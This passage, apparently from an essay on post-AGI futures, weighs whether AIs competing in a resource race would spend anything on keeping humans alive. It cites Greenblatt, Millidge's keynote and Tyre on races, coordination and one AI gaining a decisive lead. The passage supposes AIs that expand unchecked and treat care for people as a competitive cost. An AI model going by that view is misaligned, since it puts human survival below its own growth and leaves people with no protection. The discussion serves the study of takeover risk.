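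Greenblatt also acknowledged that keeping people alive would take far more resources in an all-out race. If AIs boiled the oceans while racing to expand, people would need huge shelters, and an AI that cared only a millionth or a billionth as much about people as about everything else might not devote enough resources to build them. A race would also make delay matter more. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month and one loses a month protecting people. That AI would stay half its rival's size for as long as both kept growing at that rate. An AI without rivals would lose less than a billionth of its long-run resources from the same delay. Greenblatt was optimistic that AIs would learn to coordinate before a race went that far.

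None of this depends on whether the AIs maximize or satisfice their care. Using resources on people makes them less competitive, so satisficed care has an advantage only if its threshold takes few resources to meet.

Others doubt that competition strips away everything except the drive to compete. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from a December 2025 talk, gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in a mostly uniform ocean, yet have evolved into an enormous variety rather than a single super-plankton. This is a good reason not to expect identical AIs, but a diverse population needn't include any that care about people. Another argument is that groups whose members help each other can outcompete groups whose members don't. That could favor AIs that are kind to other AIs, but their kindness would extend to people only if people were useful members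 of the group or if the AIs' concern reached beyond it, as human concern sometimes does.

Tyre allowed for an exception if one AI gained a decisive lead over everyone else. That AI would have no rivals to punish it for spending a little on people, but people would also have no other AI to protect them if the leading AI's care took one of the forms on Yudkowsky and Soares's list.
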